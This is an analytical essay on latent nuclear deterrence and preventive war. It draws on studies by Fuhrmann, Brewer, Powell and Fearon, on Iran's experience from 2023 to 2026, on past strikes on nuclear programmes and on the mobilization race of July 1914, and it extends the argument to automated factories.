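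Fuhrmann thinks his statistics matter less than his twenty case studies. His data record what each country was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing. Officials of the same government can disagree about what a rival is doing, as Israeli officials have about Iran.

### Why the studies disagree

Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted 31 countries that could make nuclear weapons at some time between 1939 and 2012. They found preliminary evidence that such countries were less likely to be targeted in a militarized dispute, meaning a threat, show or use of force by another state. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected the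 latent capacity Iran kept under the 2015 nuclear deal to do the country more harm than good.

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Both could be right if a country suffers fewer armed threats but more economic or diplomatic pressure. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the American ambassador urged Washington to make clear that the "whole range of security and political relationships" between the two countries was at stake. That was severe coercion, but it came from an ally and involved no threat of force, so a list of military disputes would not include it.

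Which countries acquire the technology also affects the comparison. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) found that of the 32 countries that had ever had the technology, ten had built a bomb, seventeen others had pursued one, and only five had never had a weapons programme. Rivalries, alliances and economic capacity explained who acquired the technology better than energy needs did. Countries with dangerous rivals would have had more disputes with or without a plant, so a simple comparison makes latency look worse than it is.

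Two other effects make latency look like a better deterrent. Many latent states are American allies, and an American guarantee may be what protects them. If an enemy bombs a country's first reactor before it has an enrichment or reprocessing plant, as Israel did in Syria in 2007, that country counts as a victim without latency. Statistical controls can reduce all these distortions, but the answer may depend on which controls researchers choose.

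Fuhrmann's own explanation is that earlier studies, including his with Tkach, grouped restrained and racing countries together. If two-thirds of cases gained 10 per cent from a plant and the rest lost 20 per cent, the average effect would be zero. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on judging which programmes are restrained. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, give it high priority with broad domestic support, and do not intend to turn back. Outsiders often learn these things decades later, so enemies have to guess at the time.

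Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied a different use of latency, winning concessions from Washington by threatening to build a bomb. He found that the "sweet spot" is being able to produce fissile material without having gone much further. A country with too little technology cannot make the threat believable, and one with too much cannot convince Washington that it will stop if it gets what it wants.

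Volpe suspected that deterrence has the same problem, while Fuhrmann thinks that a country closer to the bomb deters better, so long as it still looks restrained. In terms of the sum above, each technical step raises both *a* and *u*, and Volpe and Fuhrmann disagree about which rises faster. By 2023 Iran's nuclear technology was past Volpe's middle range and the country faced more threat than almost any other latent state, so its experience is the best available test.

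### Iran's early gains

The Iranian government had three ways to try to deter an attack. It armed allied groups across the region, including Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza. It had a large force of missiles and drones, and it could probably make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer 2026) traces how Iran used this nuclear capability during the war that began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Eric Brewer, a former US official now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, worked from public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials, so his account of Iranian thinking is partly inference.

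For about six months the strategy seemed to work. Iran-backed groups carried out 19 attacks in ten days before the United States first struck back. In November 2023 and March 2024 the United States persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme. Iran, meanwhile, resumed its faster production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. When asked on television in January 2024 whether it was time for a bomb, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, said that Iran had already achieved deterrence without one.

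Brewer thinks the fear of nuclear expansion probably contributed to American restraint. But the Biden administration already had little wish to escalate, because it wanted to keep the war from spreading and hoped for a new agreement with Iran. When a militia attack killed three American soldiers in January 2024, the United States hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Israel never showed similar restraint towards Iran's allies.

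April 2024 brought a more direct test of whether Iran's latent capacity deterred attack. Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus on 1 April, and on 13 April Iran launched more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Before Israel responded, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Iranian officials had hinted at this before, but Brewer counts these weeks as the first time they openly threatened to build the bomb. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site but did not attack the site itself. Iranian officials may have concluded that the threat had worked.

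### How the threats fell away

Over the next six months Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas and destroyed about two-thirds of Hezbollah's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October, with little military effect. On 26 October Israel retaliated by striking the missile-fuel mixers described in the previous section and destroying Iran's best air-defence batteries.

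Iran had more reason than ever to make its nuclear threat, but its officials made it less often. Between the two October strikes, the most prominent calls for a change of doctrine came from 39 of the 290 members of parliament and an anonymous source. Eslami instead stressed that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran had promised not to build the bomb, would be slow. Brewer concludes that the government had come to fear that its threats would invite an attack. Iran also had a more moderate president by then, Masoud Pezeshkian, which probably explains part of the change in tone.

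Iranians disagreed about what to do, and calls for a new nuclear doctrine came from some moderate conservatives and reformists as well as hardliners. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in May and November that Iran would change its doctrine if its existence were at stake. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and when students asked him in November whether it was time to build them, he avoided the question. In January 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that the public debate had strengthened the advocates of a bomb, who were pressing him to restart the programme he had halted in 2003.

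From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw signs that Iranian scientists were working on computer modelling, explosives and metals in ways that could help in making a nuclear weapon. Late in 2024 or early in 2025, the scientists reportedly began to look at cruder designs that would be quicker to build. Israel, Iran's most dangerous enemy, knew about much of this and was becoming more convinced that Iran would build a bomb, even as Iranian officials talked about one less.

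### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing the enrichment plants and the tunnels at Isfahan. On 28 February 2026 the two countries began a much larger war to topple the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces. Iran's nuclear capacity deterred neither attack. Brewer argues that this capacity helped bring about the first attack, which left Iran weak enough to invite the second.

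Brewer finds that American pressure explains why Israel spared Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024 better than fear of an Iranian bomb does. The Biden administration urged Israel not to hit nuclear or oil sites, while the Trump administration accepted an attack, and Israel struck soon after the American position changed. The two administrations differed partly over risk. Biden's officials feared, among other things, that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or build a bomb, so Iran's latent capacity may have protected it slightly through its effect on American policy.

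Brewer gives several reasons why Iran's latent capacity did not deter Israel in 2025. Israel's leaders had become more willing to take risks after October 2023. They doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and their intelligence was good enough that they expected to detect a dash for the bomb and stop it. They also feared Hezbollah and Iran's missiles much less than before. In the sum above, *a* had fallen, *u* had risen, and the weaker Iranian forces had raised *G*. Any one of these changes might have been enough for deterrence to fail.

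Iran's failure to deter attack counts against Fuhrmann's theory if Iran met the theory's conditions. Iran could make fissile material, and the stakes were high. Brewer thinks it probably also met the third condition, restraint, because American and Israeli intelligence both judged that Khamenei had not yet ordered a bomb. That counts as restraint under Fuhrmann's definition, so the theory would give Iran a good chance of deterring an attack.

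Two months before the June strikes, Fuhrmann (2025) warned in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was bent on getting the bomb. That belief removed the deterrent value of threatening to build one and strengthened the case for bombing. He thought Iran could still deter its enemies through the threat of a delayed attack or through doubt if it convinced them that enough of its programme would survive a first strike, and that this might be easier than it looked.

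Much of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived, and the experts cited earlier still thought in August 2026 that Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. It had apparently not done so in the fourteen months since Israel crossed the line Iranian officials had drawn. Besides the uranium, Iran needed working centrifuges, safe workshops and a decision to use them.

Iran is a clear failure for the theory if restraint means what a government does, but it fits if restraint means what enemies believe. The second reading makes the theory harder to use, because a government has no reliable way to know what its enemies believe until they attack or hold back, and inspectors cannot measure it either. Fuhrmann always said that even a country in the best position might fail to deter an attack. One failure doesn't refute a claim about odds, but attacks on latent states are so rare that one this large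 should lower anyone's estimate of how well latency deters.

The 2026 war also exposed a limit of latent deterrence that Fuhrmann had acknowledged in 2024. He said that a country would probably have to be days away from a bomb for latency to protect it against an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003, because otherwise the invader would overthrow the government first. No public estimate put Iran that close to a bomb in February 2026. Iran did cause heavy harm with weapons it already had, by striking American bases and Gulf energy sites and controlling traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Brewer notes that Iran had been far more cautious in 2024 and 2025, when it believed that its enemies' aims were limited.

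### What Japan and South Korea can take from it

When asked in August 2026 to revisit his argument, Fuhrmann restated the three conditions in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). He still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed. All three can make fissile material, and few observers, if any, think they are secretly building a bomb.

Japanese officials have long believed that latent capacity deters attack. A former defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, said that the country's nuclear capacity had "very great defensive deterrent functions". Joe Biden, as vice-president, warned Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not restrain North Korea. Iran's experience doesn't directly contradict this belief, because Japan has open plants under inspection, strong conventional forces and an American guarantee, all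 of which Iran lacked. But those advantages also make it hard to say how much Japan's latency adds, since China might be just as cautious if Japan had no reprocessing plant.

Latency also gives Japan some influence over the United States, which would rather station troops in Japan than see it build the bomb. That influence depends on American opposition to a Japanese bomb, and Trump has said in the past that he would accept one. If the United States stopped objecting, the threat to build a bomb would no longer sway it, though the threat might still matter to China and North Korea.

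South Korea is in a weaker position because it has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing, so it could not quickly make enough material for a bomb. Its politicians have talked openly about acquiring nuclear weapons, but Brewer cites research that finds it has struggled to turn such talk into leverage. In November 2025 the US government said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Plants would shorten the country's path to a bomb, and Iran's example suggests that the years spent building them are risky for a state without a strong protector. South Korea has the United States as its protector, so its greater risk may be American pressure like that it faced in the 1970s.

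Governments without such a protector could draw a worse lesson. Whitlark and Mehta wrote in 2019 that Iran had suffered less for its programme than Iraq or Syria, whose nuclear sites enemies had bombed, and that this might encourage others to stop at latency. That comparison no longer holds. A government that feels threatened might now give up the technology altogether, or decide that latency is the most dangerous position and rush to build a weapon in secret.

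### Capacity without a bomb

The weapons a country could rebuild with automated factories would mostly be drones, shells and missiles, and the theory of latent nuclear deterrence only partly applies to them.

Deterrence by proliferation hardly works for drones, because it depends on other states dreading the moment when a country first owns the weapon. Every army already buys drones, and no treaty forbids them. Rivals expect a country to have them whether or not anyone attacks it, so *a* and *u* are both close to 1 and the difference between them is close to zero. Doubt about whether a country has hidden weapons also deters less, since one hidden nuclear bomb could destroy a city, while 10,000 hidden drones would make an invasion somewhat harder.

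That leaves delayed attack. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker, from deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the attack fail. A latent bomb deters mainly by punishment, while factories that can switch to weapons deter mostly by denial, and only if the war lasts long enough for them to matter. Suppose the earlier imaginary country, whose plants could make 4 million drones a year, starts converting the plants on the day of an attack.

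| Length of the war | Drones made if conversion takes 25 days | Drones made if conversion takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 | about 219,000 |
| 60 days | about 384,000 | about 647,000 |

An attacker planning a three-week campaign could ignore the slower factories but would have to plan for the faster ones or destroy them at the start. Fast conversion would therefore help against the quick conquests that worried Waltz. The table leaves out bombing, power cuts and the time needed to train crews, all of which favour the attacker.

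Factories also have some advantages over a latent bomb. A government that converts them to make drones breaks no taboo and faces no sanctions, so its threat to do so is easy to believe. Hundreds of ordinary workshops are harder to destroy than three enrichment plants. But the threatened harm is much smaller, and a state that expects to win quickly may ignore it.

Two wars suggest that attackers discount latent capacity. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that American industry was many times larger than their own, but they attacked, hoping to secure their conquests before it could produce a fleet. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting a short war. Ukraine now makes millions of drones a year, but neither government could have predicted that output from the workshops Ukraine had in 2022. Fuhrmann's theory depends on enemies knowing about a country's capacity before they decide whether to attack,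 and an enrichment plant is much easier to notice than garages that might one day assemble drones.

A country that wanted its factories to deter attack would therefore have to show what they could do, perhaps by converting a few plants in an annual exercise and inviting foreign officers to count the output. This would be more convincing than a claim about software, because observers could time the conversion and test the weapons. But an enemy could use what it learned to choose targets, as it could with inspections of rebuilding sites.

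## Whether a short lead time invites preventive war

A country's enemies can judge from its latent capacity how strong it may soon become, and an enemy that expects to be much weaker later has a reason to fight now. But war is wasteful, so both sides should usually be able to reach a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to reach one even if neither is mistaken about the other's strength or aims.

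Fearon argues that the rising state cannot bind itself. It would promise to limit its demands in return for being left alone, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court will enforce the promise. The declining state may attack even if it never expects the rising state to invade, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

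### What a rising state can offer

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a condition that can be checked with numbers. Each year, two states divide a prize worth 1. They value each year's prize at *δ* times the previous year's, so all the prizes together are worth 1/(1 − *δ*). War destroys a share *c* of that total and gives the rest to the winner. The rising state's chance of winning is *p* this year and *p* + Δ from next year on.

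If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(1 − *δ*). If it waits, the riser can give it at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. From next year the riser could get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *c*) a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and the declining state can count on only what remains. War follows if

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{1-\delta} \;>\; 1 + \delta\,\frac{1-(p+\Delta)(1-c)}{1-\delta}.$$

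When both sides value the future almost as much as the present, this year's gift has little effect and the condition reduces to Δ(1 − *c*) > *c*.

Suppose East and West dispute a prize worth 1 a year. With a discount factor *δ* of 0.95, the prize is worth 20 in total, and war would destroy a fifth of it. East's chance of beating West will rise from 30 per cent this year to 70 per cent next year. West can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 from fighting now. The most East can credibly offer is the whole of this year's prize, worth 1, and later shares worth 8.36 today, or 9.36 in all, so West attacks. A permanent split that gave West 12 and East 8 would be better for both than war today. But East could get 11.2 by fighting once it was strong, so West has no reason to believe it would keep accepting 8. If East's chance were going to rise only to 50 per cent, its best offer would be 12.4, and West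 would accept it.

Powell shows that the same logic covers preemptive attack. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as growth does. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, patient states cannot reach a stable deal when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A few workshops that one air raid could destroy might create a gap that large, but duplicated or buried workshops probably would not.

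### How much speed matters

East could do better if its rise were slow, because it could hand over the whole prize every year until the shift was complete. The table uses the same numbers but spreads the rise from 30 to 70 per cent evenly over different periods. West's value for fighting at the start is 11.2 in every case.

| Time East takes to rise | Most East can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13.3 | Peace |
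| 5 years | 11.3 | Peace, narrowly |
| 4 years | 10.9 | War |
| 1 year | 9.4 | War |
| 3 weeks | 8.8 | War |

West keeps the peace if East takes ten years to rearm, but attacks if East takes one. Shortening the time from one year to three weeks changes West's incentive to attack very little, because East's offer was already too small to prevent war. But it can remove West's chance to attack. If West needs 40 days to notice the rearmament and decide what to do, it has 325 days left to attack if East needs a year to rearm, and none if East needs three weeks.

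West would then have to attack before East had decided to rearm, while East was still building the factories that made rearmament fast. Building them could take years and would be easier to see. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to an even earlier target. It claims that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

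The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described such periods in *Causes of War* (1999) as windows of opportunity (a fading chance to attack) or windows of vulnerability (a growing exposure to attack). He thought windows were harmful even without a war, because a declining state hurries its diplomacy, takes larger risks and sees little value in agreements that its rival will soon be strong enough to break. He also thought that leaders often saw windows that did not exist. A government watching a neighbour automate its industry could easily make that mistake, since it would have to guess what the factories could do before anyone had tried to convert them to weapons production.

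The table probably overstates the danger, because it treats East's gain as permanent and assumes that both sides know how large the shift will be. If West can rebuild as quickly, East's lead is only temporary. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states as estimating future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that the usual models predict too much war. That result is less reassuring for automated industry, where past output might be a poor guide to what a factory can make next month.

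### Attacks without evidence

In Powell's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever it does, as a country might through economic growth. Rearmament is a choice, and Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that the risk of preventive war depends on how well rivals can observe that choice. If they can see it perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters any large and rapid build-up. If they may miss it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

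Suppose West would lose 100 if East secretly rearmed, and would lose 20 by launching a preventive attack, which would always succeed. If West has no evidence either way, attacking is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance that East is arming is above 20 per cent. The only stable rate of arming is therefore 20 per cent, because West would always attack if East armed more often and never attack if East armed less often, which would let East arm safely. At that rate, four in five attacks would hit a country that was not arming. If better weapons reduced West's loss from attacking to 5, the stable rate would fall to 5 per cent, and 19 in 20 attacks would be mistakes.

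When an attack would do the attacker little harm, other states are less likely to arm in secret, but the attacks that do occur are more likely to hit states that were not arming. The United States made this mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Saddam Hussein had already stopped. Fast factories push states toward preventive war, because evidence of a three-week conversion may arrive only after the weapons have been built. Inspectors who could report a conversion within hours would push them back toward peace.

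### Who has been attacked

Most of the evidence on whether governments act this way comes from nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or material in countries without the bomb. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers set back its production by a few months in 1943. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991 and 1993. Other governments came close. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant.

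Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. The main predictor was a history of violent conflict between the two countries. Highly autocratic governments and those whose foreign policies differed sharply from the attacker's were also more likely targets. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A team that reran the original data and code in 2020 got the same figures, which confirms the arithmetic, but the conclusion still rests on a small number of attacks.

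Most of those attacks took place during wars that had already begun. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. Israel did attack in 2025, but only after the two countries had fired at each other directly in 2024, so the link between past fighting and attacks held up better than the forecast. Horschig, in *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, finds that preventive attacks trended upward overall from 1942 to 2023.

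It is less clear whether the expected consequences of an attack hold governments back. In an earlier version of the analysis, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that neither likely retaliation nor foreign condemnation deterred attackers. Yet Fuhrmann's case histories include officials who gave those reasons for holding back, among them Indians who feared condemnation for attacking Kahuta. The countries best able to retaliate may also be the ones their rivals fear most, which could hide the deterrent effect of likely retaliation in the statistics.

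### China, 1963–1964

The United States had been willing to fight China in Korea a decade earlier. John F. Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed attacking China's nuclear plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in action against the programme.

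In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack, which might only delay the programme. Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided in September against an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb on 16 October. The bomb used uranium rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most.

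The planners thought the shift in power (Powell's Δ) would be small, because the United States had almost 30,000 warheads and China would have a handful. A disarmed United States would have faced a much larger shift. The case suggests that governments with big arsenals are more willing to tolerate a new nuclear power, and that other governments would be less patient with the first state to rebuild after abolition.

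### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq and that the IAEA inspected. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs.

Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is much more doubtful. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Saddam committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money, according to the Modern War Institute's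 *Operation Opera Redux*, and despite much waste Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb by 1991.

Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, and that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme again. Nobody can know what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. But Iraq's later secret programme was harder to find. In 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because the United States did not know they existed. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned of the same result in Iran, though no Iranian bomb had appeared by August 2026.

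A former nuclear power would be a worse target than Iraq was, because it would still have its designs and engineers after its plants were bombed. A Belfer Center policy brief makes a similar distinction between hitting a suspect research reactor and attacking a state that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel.

### Would ordinary factories be next?

Civilian use has given nuclear plants little protection. Iraq bombed the reactor at Bushehr, which was meant to produce electricity. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed an Iraqi plant because it housed machine tools that could help make centrifuges. In August that year American missiles had destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which Washington suspected of making an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence for that proved weak. The strike was also retaliation for the bombing of two American embassies,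 so it is an imperfect precedent for preventive war.

Israel could set back the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programs with one raid each because both countries had put their main facility in one place. Ordinary workshops would be scattered. Suppose a country could make 4 million drones a year in 400 workshops, and its enemy knew of half of them. If the enemy destroyed all of those, the country could still make 2 million a year. An attacker would do better to hit the few plants that all the workshops depend on, such as explosives plants and power stations. Israel took this approach in 2024 when it struck the mixers Iran used to make missile fuel.

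Attacking a country's civilian industry would also probably start a general war. Under the simplified condition, preventive war is worthwhile only if the shift in the odds exceeds *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys two-fifths, the shift must exceed 67 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. Factories spread through cities therefore give their owner some protection, at great risk to the people who live there. That protection would be weaker in a disarmed world, where no country could retaliate against an early attack with nuclear weapons.

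Suspicion might last much longer than any single crisis. Inspectors can check that an enrichment plant is making reactor fuel, but they cannot check what a factory that can switch products in days will make next month. The owner's rivals would have to stay on guard permanently, and Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring a threat forever costs more than trying to remove it. If West now held 65 per cent of the prize, it would do better to fight once deterrence cost it more than 9 per cent of the prize each year, since fighting is worth 56 per cent a year to it. Few countries spend that much on defence in peacetime, so this spending alone would rarely cause a war, but it would make a declining state more willing to start one for other reasons.

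Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to avert preventive war by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals take some too, to reduce the motive for attacking them. A country ahead in automation could sell its rivals the same machines, which would shrink Δ without closing any factories. It would have to do so while its lead was still small, and the machines would also let those rivals rearm faster.

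## Mobilization speed in the July 1914 crisis

In July 1914 each of the European great powers knew roughly how many days it needed to call up its reservists, arm them from stores and move them to the front by rail, and several feared being a few days late. Their officials left so many telegrams, diaries and memoirs that this is the best-documented case of states racing to convert latent strength into forces. The powers had preemptive motives as well as the preventive ones described in the last section, and historians still disagree about how much the race mattered.

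### What mobilization was

The continental armies trained conscripts for two or three years and then sent them home as reservists. To mobilize, a government called them up by poster or personal notice. The reservists collected uniforms and weapons at depots, joined their units and travelled to the frontier by rail, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. According to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), an army could multiply its strength in two weeks this way.

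The expected times in the table are rounded, because historians differ over when an army counts as ready.

| Country | First day of general mobilization | Expected time to get the main armies ready | Start of the main advance against a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 August | about 2 weeks | 18 August (day 17) |
| France | 2 August | about 2 weeks | 14 August (day 13) |
| Austria-Hungary | 4 August | up to 3 weeks | 23 August (day 20) |
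| Russia | 31 July | about 15 days for the first third, a month or more for most of the rest | 17 August (day 18) |

Austria-Hungary started last partly because of its railways. The emperor approved mobilization against Russia on 31 July, but the railway department had set 4 August as the first day (*July 31st, 1914* (2014)).

### Why Germany needed a slow Russia

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. The two could eventually field far more men, but Germany had the advantage of speed. Under the plan associated with Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the General Staff, Germany would leave its eastern border lightly defended, send most of its army west and defeat France in about six weeks. The troops would then cross Germany by rail to meet the Russians.

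A rough calculation shows why a few days mattered to German generals. Suppose Germany's armies were ready on day 15 and Russia's main force on day 40, with both countries starting together. Germany would have 25 days to beat France. Russia's general mobilization began two days before Germany's, which cut the period to 23 days. Russia had also started quiet preparations on 26 July, a week before Germany mobilized. If these had been as effective as full mobilization, Germany would have had only 18 days. They fell well short of that, so the actual loss was between two and seven days.

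France had fortified its border with Germany, so Schlieffen planned to go around the forts through Belgium. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, decided not to cross the Netherlands as well, which left the right wing of the army a narrow route past Liège. The city had a ring of forts and controlled a vital railway junction, with tunnels and bridges that the Belgians could blow up. Moltke wrote before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège, and that Germany could take it only by surprise, before the defenders had fortified the gaps between the forts.

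Special units of Germany's peacetime army would attack Liège as soon as the government ordered mobilization, long before the reservists arrived. Russia, France and Austria-Hungary could mobilize and wait at the frontier, but Germany had no plan for doing so. The planners kept the attack secret even from the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg.

### From 24 July to 4 August

On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of its heir, Franz Ferdinand, at Sarajevo. Russian ministers met on 24 and 25 July, resolved to support Serbia even if that meant war, and approved secret measures to speed up any later mobilization. The historian Marc Trachtenberg stresses these meetings in *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), an exchange about responsibility for the war. Orders for the Russian measures went out overnight on 25–26 July. Berlin had its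 first reports within hours, and German intelligence was sure by the afternoon of 27 July. France also began quiet preparations on 25 July, and on 26 July Moltke drafted a demand that Belgium let German troops through, according to *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's last years.

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Russia then announced that it would mobilize the next day against Austria-Hungary alone. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, later said he had wanted to avoid being surprised by Austrian preparations. In 1912 Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia, next to the Russian border, without Russian intelligence noticing.

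Russia's generals then told the civilians that the army had no plan for a partial mobilization. Improvising one would disrupt the railways and make a general mobilization impossible later. On 29 July the Tsar signed two decrees, one for partial and one for general mobilization (Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*). He approved general mobilization that evening, cancelled it after a telegram from the Kaiser, and let the partial one go ahead.

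Others also cited timetables as reasons to act. Moltke told Bethmann that Germany's military situation was getting worse every day. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that once German preparations began, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, after learning of Russia's partial mobilization, Bethmann demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement, but he held to this position for only a few hours.

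Later that day Sazonov persuaded the Tsar to order general mobilization, partly because he feared that Germany would otherwise finish its preparations in secret. The order went out at about 6 p.m. Moltke was urging Austria-Hungary to mobilize, arguing that every hour of delay gave Russia a larger head start. The next morning the Austrian foreign minister compared this message with Bethmann's and asked which of the two men ran the German government.

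Berlin received reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilization at 11:45 a.m. on 31 July and ordered preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Germany then gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing, and France eighteen hours to say whether it would stay neutral. Neither gave way. On 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, and both Germany and France ordered general mobilization. A misleading report from London made the Kaiser hope that France would stay out, so he asked Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

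Germany sent its demand to Belgium on 2 August and declared war on France the next day, saying that it could not let France choose the moment to attack. German troops entered Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. The attack on Liège began on 5 August. The city fell on 7 August and the last forts on 16 August, two days before the main advance.

### Whether the fear of being late caused the war

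The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". Schelling and Kahn treated it as a preemptive war, driven by the advantage of moving first. Van Evera tested this claim against Russia's three mobilization decisions, France's early measures and Germany's attack on Liège. He found that leaders thought a lead of one to three days would matter and that many believed they or their enemies could prepare in secret. Russia, France and Germany tried to hide four of the five actions.

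Van Evera calculates that rivals noticed most of the major secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so a government could gain at most two to four days by going first. He concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure". Even that modest incentive to preempt depended on a mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured defenders, so a few days' lead should have been worth little. He gives more weight to Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength. Russia planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent in four years and to build strategic railways, and Moltke said in May 1914 that Germany should fight while it could still win.

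Trachtenberg is more doubtful that military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. He thinks the Russians knew how risky their first measures were, since they took them secretly. On 30 July the French advised Russia to say that it was slowing its preparations while continuing them. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short a political process that might have produced a settlement. But he points out that only the threat of war had made governments interested in a settlement, and that they had hardly discussed its terms.

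Two replies to Trachtenberg put the main responsibility back on Germany. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the order of the mobilizations is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. The historian Stephen Schuker argues that Germany's governing elite was the only one to find an excuse to strike first. Van Evera's evidence partly supports them, since Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general mobilization. This is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's telegram to Vienna a few hours after he heard the same news, unless he and the generals wanted different things.

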